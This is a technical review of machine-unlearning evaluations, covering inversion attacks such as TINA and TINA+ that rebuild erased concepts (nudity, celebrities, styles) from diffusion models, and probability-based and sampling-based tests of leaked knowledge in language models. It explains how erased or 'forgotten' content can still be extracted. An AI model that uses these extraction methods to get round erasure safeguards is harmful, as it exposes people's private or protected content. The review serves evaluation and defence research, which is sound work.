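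Ordinary inversion is less exact because $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation. The usual shortcut computes the noise from $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the resulting errors add up over the steps. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced these errors by adjusting each $z_t$ until the two sides were nearly equal. It also used the null condition throughout, so that changes in how the model responds to a concept's name could not affect the result. After ESD was used to erase tench from a model, a classifier recognised the fish in 70% of the pictures rebuilt this way, compared with 30% for standard inversion with the text prompt. The paper calls successful reconstruction without text "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

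The same group's follow-up, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), undermines that claim. The researchers used their procedure to try to rebuild 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift with a network that had the usual architecture but random weights. The network had learned nothing from any picture, so every rebuilt picture that was recognised was a false positive.

| Inversion through the random network | Van Gogh recognised (%) | Taylor Swift recognised (%) |
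|---|---|---|
| Standard, without text | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, starting from a slightly noised picture | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

TINA's more accurate inversion produced more false positives than the standard method, as the algebra predicts. For Van Gogh, TINA's original success rates on erased models ranged from 44% for STEREO to 80%. A random network with no knowledge of anything scored 60%, higher than STEREO and only ten percentage points below ESD's 70%.

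Rusanovsky and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled picture through a model that had supposedly forgotten churches. When they put the patches of the regenerated picture back in order, its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only about 10% below the original's, even though no one would expect a model to have learned shuffled churches. Their two checks did show some sign of the problem in this case, since the PSNR was only 15 decibels and the seed's NLL rose from 23,050 to 23,890.

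### Checking the path as well as the seed

TINA+ checks whether the partly noised pictures on the way to the seed have the size that real noising would give them. It calls the squared length $\lVert z_t\rVert^2$ the latent energy. If someone adds noise to a compressed picture $z_0$ in the normal way, the energy at step $t$ has mean $m_t$ and variance $v_t$:

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D, \qquad v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

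The first part of the mean is what remains of the picture, and the second is the energy of the added noise. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the observed energy differs from that mean:

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

The network that always predicts zero noise fails this test badly. Suppose $\lVert z_0\rVert^2$ is 10,000. When picture and noise should contribute equally, the expected energy is 13,192, but shrinking the picture leaves only 5,000, which is 61 standard deviations too low. At the seed, the energy is about 90 standard deviations too low. Xiang and colleagues saw the energy of their random network similarly fall when it should have risen. In the unmodified Stable Diffusion, the energy followed the expected course reasonably well.

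At the last step, almost nothing of the picture should remain, so $r_T$ is practically the seed's NLL expressed in standard deviations from 23,248. TINA+ thus applies the earlier study's likelihood check along the whole path, and it uses the result to guide the inversion. While adjusting each $z_t$, it adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

which is zero unless the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. The penalty ignores excess energy because the false reconstructions showed a deficit, and inversion through a trained network can also stray moderately from the expected value. TINA+ also starts from a slightly noised copy of the picture, which skips the first steps, where tiny numerical errors have a large effect on the score.

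Starting from a noised copy reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them. Adding the penalty cut recognition to zero for both sets of 50 pictures, while the success rates for Van Gogh on erased models hardly changed, ranging from 46% to 74%. This is much better evidence than TINA's, though zero out of 50 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The published control covers only one style and one face, so the false-positive rates for objects and nudity are unknown.

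The relative distance would probably not have flagged the random network. If inversion collapses the energy of every picture, the seeds of churches and of COCO photographs end up about equally far from normal, and the ratio of their distances is close to 1. The failure would show up in the separate distances, but the seeds in the earlier study look much closer to normal. For most combinations of method and concept, the square roots of the distances were between 290 and 800 nats, or less than nine standard deviations. The exceptions were the nudity models from EraseDiff and Scissorhands, and EraseDiff's seeds had too much energy, not too little. Most of the earlier results therefore don't show the collapse that TINA+ penalises, at least at the final step.

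### What TINA+ found in erased models

Xiang and colleagues applied TINA+ to twelve erasure methods in total, eight of them for each concept in the table below. They gave it pictures from the original Stable Diffusion and used classifiers to look for the concept in the rebuilt versions. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept. "Prompt search" is the most successful of five attacks that work through the text input.

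| Concept | Prompt search, average | TINA+, average | TINA+ on STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5 | 91.7 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh | 46.9 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| Church | 49.8 | 89.5 | 78.0 |
| Garbage truck | 39.3 | 79.3 | 66.0 |
| Parachute | 56.8 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| Tench | 32.3 | 75.0 | 66.0 |

The researchers also erased three celebrities with ESD and STEREO. On the STEREO models, all five text-based attacks failed every time, while TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. The result also held for PixArt, an image model with a different architecture. After ESD removed parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ rebuilt 42 of 50 parachute pictures.

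Some of the variation between concepts probably comes from the classifiers. In the earlier study, a detector recognised tench in 78% of the pictures rebuilt through the unmodified model, compared with 96% for churches. If the classifier's recognition rate for tench is similar here, TINA+ recovered nearly all the tench that the classifier could have recognised.

Xiang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that erasure cuts the link between words and images but leaves the visual knowledge in place. In support, they report that TINA+ recovered tench from a STEREO model 66% of the time, while a learned word did so only 2% of the time. But a learned word has to describe the concept well enough for the model to draw new examples, while each TINA+ seed only has to reproduce one picture and can store far more about it. The gap could therefore reflect information the tester supplies in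 the seed as well as knowledge the model retains.

The seeds for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks didn't form visible groups, but the activations they produced inside the erased networks did. That could mean the networks still represent the concepts. However, each concept had its own erased network, so the activations may have formed four groups partly because they came from four different networks.

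TINA+ also rebuilt churches at similar rates, between 90% and 94%, for seven of the eight methods, even though these methods differ greatly in how well they resist prompt search. Xiang and colleagues did not try TINA+ on a model treated with gradient ascent, the method that resisted recovery best in Lu and colleagues' tests. If TINA+ rebuilt 90% of the churches from that model too, the likelier explanation would be that it can rebuild churches through almost any trained image model.

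### Which conclusions need a control

The earlier study's most modest claim is that, for each erased model it tested, some seeds lead the model to produce close copies of forbidden pictures. This claim needs no control, but it matters little for preventing misuse, since anyone who computes such a seed already has the picture.

The claims that these seeds reveal a memory of the concept and that many distant seeds reveal many memories both need a random-network control. Rusanovsky and colleagues used captions and different inversion methods from TINA's, so TINA's false-positive rates don't apply directly to their results. Their seeds' nearly normal energy partly supports their claims, but it can't replace running the same procedure on random weights. The suggestion that complete erasure may be intractable needs a stronger control, a model trained without the concept. If that model could also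 rebuild the pictures from suitable seeds, a model could fail the test without ever having learned the concept.

TINA+ establishes that its reconstructions depend on something the network learned, at least for the style and the face in its control, but not that the network learned the particular concept. A random network lacks even general visual skills, such as continuing an edge or removing grain from a smooth surface. A model trained on thousands of other fish would have those skills, and might well rebuild a tench without having been trained on any. Some failures on STEREO, reported in the TINA paper, do suggest that more specific knowledge matters. The rebuilt pictures kept the original composition but lost Van Gogh's brushwork and colours, so general skills were apparently not enough to restore the style.

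The unmodified PixArt may be a better control. It could not generate tench, so Xiang and colleagues used parachutes for their PixArt experiment. PixArt may still have learned what the fish looks like. But if TINA+ rebuilt pictures of tench through PixArt as often as through erased versions of Stable Diffusion, its success on the erased models would be poor evidence that they remember the fish.

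## Where does the probability go when a language model unlearns?

The probabilities that a language model gives to all possible answers to a question add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely makes others more likely. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that training can only displace this probability, and that some of it may move to answers with the same meaning. A test that scores only the original wording can't detect such a shift.

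### What the two objectives do to the target

Gradient ascent minimises the average log-probability of the answers in the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[\log P_\theta(a\mid q)\right]$$

This objective has no minimum, because a log-probability can decrease without limit. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* notes that nothing in the method stops the decrease. Even when the target's probability is practically zero, each update still lowers its logit by about the same amount, which also changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

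Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced NPO to slow this down. If $r = P_\theta(a\mid q)/P_0(a\mid q)$ is the answer's probability relative to the original model's, the objective and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla\log P_\theta(a\mid q)\right]$$

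The fraction in the gradient is a weight on the ordinary gradient-ascent update. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for multi-hop reasoning, uses $\beta = 0.1$. With that value, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely still has a weight of 0.77, and the weight reaches 0.1 only after the log-probability has dropped by about 29 nats. For a single question, NPO's update therefore has the same direction as gradient ascent throughout and slows down late.

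Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. They saw a similar difference when they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget TOFU's fictitious authors, measuring forget quality as the p-value of TOFU's truth-ratio test against a retrained model. With 1% of the authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth update under gradient ascent and then fell sharply, while under NPO it levelled off. With 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set kept the p-value above 0.05.

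Neither objective contains a term for where the lost probability should go.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model gives the target answer a probability of 0.70, a correct paraphrase 0.20 and two wrong answers 0.05 each. Unlearning then lowers the target's probability to 0.01. If the other answers gain the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, each becomes $0.99/0.30$, or 3.3, times as likely.

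| Answer | Before | After, shared in proportion | After, following the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| First wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.02 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.02 |
| Correct answers together | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The model still gives correct answers a probability of 0.67, and greedy decoding now produces the paraphrase. A test on the exact wording alone would show the target as 70 times less likely, which would suggest near-total forgetting. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for a single token whose probability falls to zero. They conclude that the model loses the word but can still express the concept through a synonym.

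Sharing in proportion assumes that training changes only the target's logit. The gradient of the target's log-probability also changes the others. For a small step of size $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta z_{\text{target}} = -\eta\,(1-p_{\text{target}}), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j$$

so an alternative that is already likely gets a larger boost than an unlikely one. The last column shows the result if each answer had its own logit and training followed these updates until the target reached 0.01. The paraphrase takes nearly everything, and correct answers end up more likely than before unlearning.

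A language model computes the logits for all its answers from the same weights, so suppressing a target answer may also lower the probability of a paraphrase that shares words with it. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found signs of such shared damage between facts. Before unlearning, facts with stronger connections to other facts tended to be easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the correlations were between −0.14 and −0.25, so more connected facts tended to be less likely to survive. Whether related answers gain or lose probability therefore depends on whether the probability they gain from the target's decline outweighs this damage.

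### The squeezing effect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tracked the probability during training. They had Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of the authors in the TOFU dataset. Before unlearning, they collected varied answers from the model with beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. They sorted these answers by likelihood into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A second language model judged the top group to be closest in meaning to the answers Llama was supposed to forget.

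Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the top group's log-probability at first rose as the target's fell. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term from earlier work on fine-tuning. The top group stayed likely under NPO, but further updates under gradient ascent damaged the model and made these answers unlikely too. The judge rated the NPO model's answers nearly as close to the originals as the top group, and much closer than a retrained model's answers, so the resemblance is unlikely to be only good guessing. However, the curves follow a sample of strings, so they show which way probability moved but not how much of the target's share went to correct answers.

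The two methods also fail in different ways. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "always" when asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, and did the same when asked which city the Acropolis is in. Its normalised probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio (inverted here so that lower means less knowledge) were all 0.00. On their own, these scores would look like perfect forgetting.

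After NPO, the model's answers were fluent. Asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, it correctly replied that "she mainly writes in English", although the normalised probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20. This is weak evidence that the model kept the knowledge, because English is easy to guess. There is stronger evidence in its answer when asked for a book by Xin Lee Williams on the theme of "The Town That Drowned". It named "The Village That Vanished", the invented title it was meant to forget, although the original sentence had a normalised probability of only 0.17. A model that had never learned the title might guess something similar, but would be unlikely to get every word right.

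### Pushing down the alternatives as well

Li and colleagues address this by having the model also unlearn its own likely answers. One version, BS-S, has the model generate likely answers to each question and adds them to the forget set. The other, BS-T, works on single tokens. Gradient ascent puts all its pressure on the target token, and BS-T moves a share $\lambda$ of that pressure to the $k$ tokens that the model currently rates highest, in proportion to their probabilities.

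BS-T's formula gives the alternatives less of a push than one might expect. If the top $k$ tokens have a combined probability of $S$, the update to an alternative among them is

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{S}\right)$$

This is still positive unless $S$ is below $\lambda$, and Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.6. A confident model has nearly all its probability in the top few tokens. In the four-answer example $S$ is 1, so every BS-T update is a gradient-ascent update multiplied by $1-\lambda$, and training would reach the same end point more slowly. However, Li and colleagues observed that both remedies steadily lowered the likely alternatives along with the target. BS-T's effect in practice probably comes from something this calculation leaves out, such as the weights that different tokens share.

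On TOFU they combined four scores into one measure of forgetting: extraction strength, exact memorisation, the probability of a paraphrase and the truth ratio. Higher values mean that the model has forgotten more. These are the results for forgetting 10% of the authors:

| Method | Forgetting, 1B model | Utility, 1B model | Forgetting, 8B model | Utility, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
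| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

By this measure, NPO already forgets exactly as much as retraining, although its answers still contain the forgotten facts. The measure therefore did not detect the squeezing effect, even though it combines four scores, one of which uses a paraphrase. The remedies could hardly improve on NPO's forgetting score and gained mostly in utility, which measures how well the model keeps what it should. They had more room to improve when the model had to forget only 1% of the authors. On the 8B model, the forgetting score was then 0.31 for NPO, 0.37 for BS-S and 0.53 for retraining.

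The pattern was similar on other benchmarks. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was 27% after NPO and 26% after either remedy, but accuracy on MMLU was 44% after NPO, 52% after BS-T and 54% after BS-S. In a test on the Harry Potter books, both remedies reduced the score for knowledge of the books to zero. A model retrained without the books scored 0.30, so a score of zero doesn't match real ignorance of them.

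The evidence that the remedies stop paraphrasing comes mainly from the judge and is hard to interpret. The judge's instructions define a similarity score of 5 as identical meaning, but the paper treats higher similarity as better forgetting. The published examples are mixed. After BS-T, the model answered fluently but wrongly that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in "the Taiwanese dialect". After BS-S, its reply to the same question was partly gibberish.

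### One likely answer or several

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift, which they call the probability seesaw. They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after a model unlearned invented private details, and found that the outcome depended on the shape of the original distribution.

Before unlearning, Llama-2-7b-chat had several likely tokens. After NPO, the token that had been second became first, which can still lead to a sensitive answer. Gradient ascent went further, pushing down one leading token after another until the probability was spread over random ones. Gemma-2-2b-it started with a single dominant token. Once training suppressed it, there was no other likely token to replace it, and the probability spread fairly evenly over random tokens.

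The proportional rule gives the same result. If the target has probability 0.97 and thirty unrelated tokens have 0.001 each, lowering the target to 0.01 raises each of the others to only 0.033. Squeezing therefore requires an alternative that was already likely. But the distribution at one position isn't enough to tell whether squeezing can happen, because a model with one likely next token may still have several likely ways to state the fact when the question changes.

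With ReLearn, Xu and colleagues choose where the probability goes by training the model to give relevant but vague answers, for example that fans can contact a person through "conventional electronic communication channels". They counted 88% of ReLearn's answers about the private details as forgotten, compared with 99% for NPO and 100% for gradient ascent, both combined with training on the retain set. But they rated the fluency of ReLearn's answers at 4.94 out of 5, compared with 1.12 for NPO and 1.01 for gradient ascent.

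A new answer can make the old one much less likely without changing how likely the old one is relative to the wrong answers. In the four-answer example, suppose a vague reply took 90% of the probability and the others kept their proportions. The target would fall to 0.07 but would still be 14 times as likely as either wrong answer. The truth ratio would reveal this difference because it scores the target against false alternatives.

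Zhai and colleagues instead flatten the distribution. Their method, PALU, moves the logits of the likeliest tokens towards one common value, so that the target and its synonyms end up about equally likely. It does this only for the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase. With 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors to forget, it raised forget quality from NPO's 0.63 to 0.71 on Llama-2-7B and to 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are p-values, and all are far above 0.05, so the test found no clear difference from retraining even for NPO. Because PALU leaves the later tokens alone, a tester who supplies the start of the phrase might find the rest still likely.

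A model that never learned a fact still favours some answers over others. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* asked three models that had never learned about Hsiao Yun-Hwa for her father's profession, and they favoured the same few guesses. One of these, "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", had a probability between 15% and 41% in all three models, but unlearning with NPO had reduced it to $e^{-29.9}$. NPO had moved the probability to rambling passages about hairdressers and electricians, while gradient ascent had moved it to repetitions of the word "narratives".

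That last result differs from the fluent paraphrases Li and colleagues reported after NPO. The two experiments used different training settings. For example, the learning rate was ten times higher in the one that produced the rambling text. The same objective seems able to shift probability to either paraphrases or nonsense, depending on how aggressively and how long the model is trained, so a tester can't tell where to look from the method's name.

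### Scoring a set of answers

A tester can follow the content of an answer by collecting a set $C$ of different wordings and adding up their probabilities:

$$P(C\mid q) = \sum_{a\in C} P(a\mid q)$$

Each wording has to include the end-of-answer marker. Otherwise the probability of a short answer would include every longer answer that begins with the same words, and the sum could count some of them twice. Each probability also has to be the full product of the token probabilities, without normalisation for length. No list contains every correct wording, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of correct content.

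*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes a similar approach. It measured how well a model had unlearned a standard refusal by the fall in the average log-likelihood of that sentence and 20 phrases with a similar meaning. But averaging log-likelihoods can hide a shift in probability from one wording to another. In the four-answer example with proportional sharing, the target's log-probability falls by 4.25 nats and the paraphrase's rises by 1.19. The combined probability of the two correct answers falls only from 0.90 to 0.67, or by 0.30 nats, but their average log-probability falls by 1.53 nats, which would suggest that correct answers had become less than a quarter as likely.

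The set should include the original wording, because a paraphrase alone can mislead too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors. It reported forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, where zero is a perfect match with retraining. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on paraphrased answers, which TOFU prescribes, but it was −31.05 on the original answers, some of which the model still recited word for word.

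A collapsed model needs a further check. Suppose gradient ascent gave 99.9% of the probability to a meaningless token and left the four answers in the proportions they had after unlearning. The correct answers would have a combined probability of only 0.00067, but would still make up 67% of the four answers' total. Reporting both figures, along with the probability outside the four answers, would distinguish this case from one in which wrong answers had replaced the right ones.

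Tests published in 2026 widen the set in other ways, mostly by judging generated answers instead of adding up likelihoods. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) rewords each question several times, has a judge rate the model's greedy answer to each version and reports the worst case, because an average could hide one answer that reveals the fact among nine safe ones. It repeats the test with a few random question-answer pairs from the retain set placed before the question, to see whether related content leads the model to recall the forgotten fact. For questions about the retain set, it reports the average, since rewording a question can lead to a different but equally good answer.

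Translations can also serve as paraphrases. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses a separate model to check whether an answer in one language and the true answer imply each other. After Qwen2.5-7B learned facts in English and then unlearned them in German, its score on questions in Russian fell by only 5 points.

A model may also lose every wording of a fact and still be able to deduce it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the chains of facts from which someone could rebuild each target fact. Rebuilding the target requires every link in a chain, so the chain's score is the model's lowest confidence in any link. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the chain scores 0.3. If these numbers are probabilities, the score is an upper limit on the chance that the model has all three links right. Unlearning breaks a chain when the model answers incorrectly or with "I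 don't know" for at least one link. The test also samples 30 facts within three steps of the target but outside every chain, to check that unlearning hasn't destroyed everything nearby.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* also applies FADE to text. FADE needs no list of answers because it scores the unlearned model's samples with a retrained model, and the retrained model's samples with the unlearned one. On TOFU, with 100 samples per question, none of five unlearning methods produced a model as close to a retrained model as two retrained models were to each other. NPO often levelled off far from that baseline, and gradient ascent moved further away as training continued. A large distance can come from paraphrases of the forgotten fact or from a word repeated endlessly, so FADE detects that probability has moved to the wrong outputs, but the sum over correct answers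 is needed to tell whether those outputs still contain the fact.

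## Does scoring find knowledge that sampling misses?

If a model gives a forbidden answer with probability $p$ each time it responds, the chance that the answer appears at least once in $k$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An answer with probability $p=0.002$ has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples. Longer answers can be too improbable to find by sampling in practice. If each token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.35, the whole answer has a probability of about 8 in 10 billion, and a tester would need about 3 billion samples for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Scoring the same answer takes one pass through the network.

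Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each position, so its output depends on how tokens rank rather than on the value of $p$. If the answer's token has probability 0.35 at each of the twenty positions and no other token has a higher one, greedy decoding produces the whole answer on the first attempt, although sampling would almost never produce it. If another token has probability 0.40 at the first position, greedy decoding picks that token and never starts the answer.

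In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open language model, the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, failed because the true token ranked second at one position, though it ranked first at all the others. Under sampling, the full continuation had a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average to produce it.

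The same score gives the number of attempts $n$ needed to see the text at least once with a chosen probability $P$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The true continuations appeared about as often as a single scoring pass predicted.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the emails under greedy decoding, while sampling would eventually reproduce 9.04%. With few attempts, though, sampling found less than greedy decoding. When they counted only emails that were 99.9% certain to appear, sampling needed more than 169 attempts to match greedy decoding.

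With enough attempts, a model might also produce text that it never saw. To test this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the experiment on emails from a spam collection outside the training data. After 500,000 attempts, the model would have produced 0.3% of these emails with 90% probability, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Most of the Enron matches therefore probably come from memory, although some of the difference could be because one collection is easier to predict.

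In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to 200 books, a scale that sampling could hardly match. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the second half of each window given the first. *The Great Gatsby* alone yields about 27,000 windows. A passage counted as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, so testing this short novel by sampling would take tens of millions of generated passages.

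Most of the 14 models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It generated almost the whole book when prompted with the first few words.

Their threshold is deliberately strict, because 50 tokens reach 0.1% only if their average probability is about 0.87. The twenty-token answer above would fall short by a factor of more than a million, but its average of 0.35 per token could be far higher than a model without that knowledge would assign. The model may therefore retain some knowledge of a passage that scores below the threshold.

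### Wordings nobody thought to score

Scoring requires the tester to choose the exact words to score. After unlearning, the squeezing effect might leave the original sentence with a probability of one in a billion while all the correct wordings together have 5%. A judge who read 128 samples would find at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. The share of correct samples estimates the total probability of all correct wordings, including those no one would have thought to list.

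Near-copies raise the same problem. Cooper and colleagues report that greedy decoding can often produce almost word-for-word copies of passages whose exact wording has a probability of only about 0.1%. A tester who looked only at that probability would expect to need about a thousand attempts to extract such a passage.

Sampling has its own blind spot, since a clean set of samples may only mean that the tester stopped too early. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate how much leakage could still be there. If $S$ of $n$ samples leak, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the probability of a leak is at most

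$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution. With no leaks, this is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. After 128 clean samples, a tester can be 95% confident only that the leak probability is below 2.3%. After 1,024 clean samples, the limit is 0.3%.

For scores that measure partial leaks, they bound the probability that an answer reveals more than a share $x$ of the information:

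$$M_{\text{gen}}(x) = 1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

$F_n(x)$ is the share of samples that score $x$ or less. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, so it is looser. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 3.8 percentage points, however clean the samples are.

Scholten and colleagues applied the first bound to the model from *Who's Harry Potter?*, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but the upper bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper bound only limits how often the model could leak, and even 20 samples with no leaks would give a bound of 14%, so these results don't show that the model leaked a tenth of the time on those questions. Some samples did contain correct answers, so the model leaked to some extent, but only a lower bound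 could establish a minimum rate.

They also found that two unlearning methods could have identical greedy scores on a TOFU question but very different distributions over 1,024 sampled answers. Their remedy trains the model to concentrate its probability on fewer answers to questions about the forget set. It also switches to greedy decoding whenever the model is confident. Greedy decoding doesn't change the weights, so it hides content from sampling but not from a tester who reads the raw probabilities.

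These bounds and likelihood scores both hold only for the prompts tested. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the task-vector method cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 59% on direct questions about the forgotten facts, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

### What the sampler lets through

Two common settings determine which tokens a sampler can draw. Temperature, $T$, changes each token's probability from $p(v)$ to

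$$\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and discards the rest.

Suppose two wrong tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and the true one has 0.05. At a temperature of 0.2, the true token's probability drops to about 4 in a million. With a top-p of 0.8, it drops to zero, so sampling never produces it.

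Reisizadeh and colleagues varied temperature and top-p on TOFU and found that top-p mattered more. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage hardly rose as they drew more samples, even at a temperature of 1, but it did rise with a temperature of 0.2 and no top-p limit. This is probably because a top-p of 0.2 leaves only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, which makes sampling almost greedy. At a low temperature, the sampler can still choose a token that is only slightly less likely. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 and the true one 0.40, the sampler draws the true one 36% of the time at a temperature of 0.2.

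In one question, the researchers asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930. With both settings at 0.2, the most revealing of 128 answers from an NPO model was "Amos Golan", which was also the retrained model's guess. Once the researchers removed the top-p limit, the NPO model correctly named Moshe Ben-David in at least one sample, while the retrained model's most revealing answer was still Amos Golan.

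A tester can also apply a sampler's rules to the scores, as Hayes et al. and Cooper et al. do when they set the probability of every token outside the top 40 to zero. The resulting scores describe the risk to users of a system with those settings. Raw probabilities are better for finding out what the model itself retains, because a sampler can exclude a token to which the model assigns a high probability.

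### Leakage in the worst of many samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed their measure, leak@k, for a user who asks the same question repeatedly and needs only one revealing answer. Each answer receives a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and leak@k is the expected highest score among $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

Taking the highest of exactly $k$ answers would give a correct estimate on average, but a noisy one. They instead draw $n=200$ answers, sort the scores from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(n)}$, and calculate what amounts to

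$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} s_{(j)}\,\binom{j-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all choices of $k$ answers in which $s_{(j)}$ is the highest score, so the sum is the average highest score over all those choices. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of them leak, the formula reduces to $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 200 answers and $k=128$, the estimate is 0 if none leak and 0.64 if one does. This jump from 0 to 0.64 makes the estimate for a single question unreliable, but the errors largely average out over TOFU's 400 questions. When the researchers repeated the whole measurement 25 times on one model, the standard deviation was 0.007.

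For TOFU, a separate language model scores each answer by checking whether it implies the true answer. Comparing wording would have been misleading. One model's answer that Carmen Montenegro writes fantasy scored 0.8 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, although her true genre is historical fiction.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B after forgetting 10% of the authors, sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO+ENT adds Scholten and colleagues' concentration training to NPO, and BLUR-NPO adds a rule for prioritizing between forgetting and retention. LoUK is a parameter-efficient method. PMC and RULE train the model on its own answers. The last column is the average score on the retain set.

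| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
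| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

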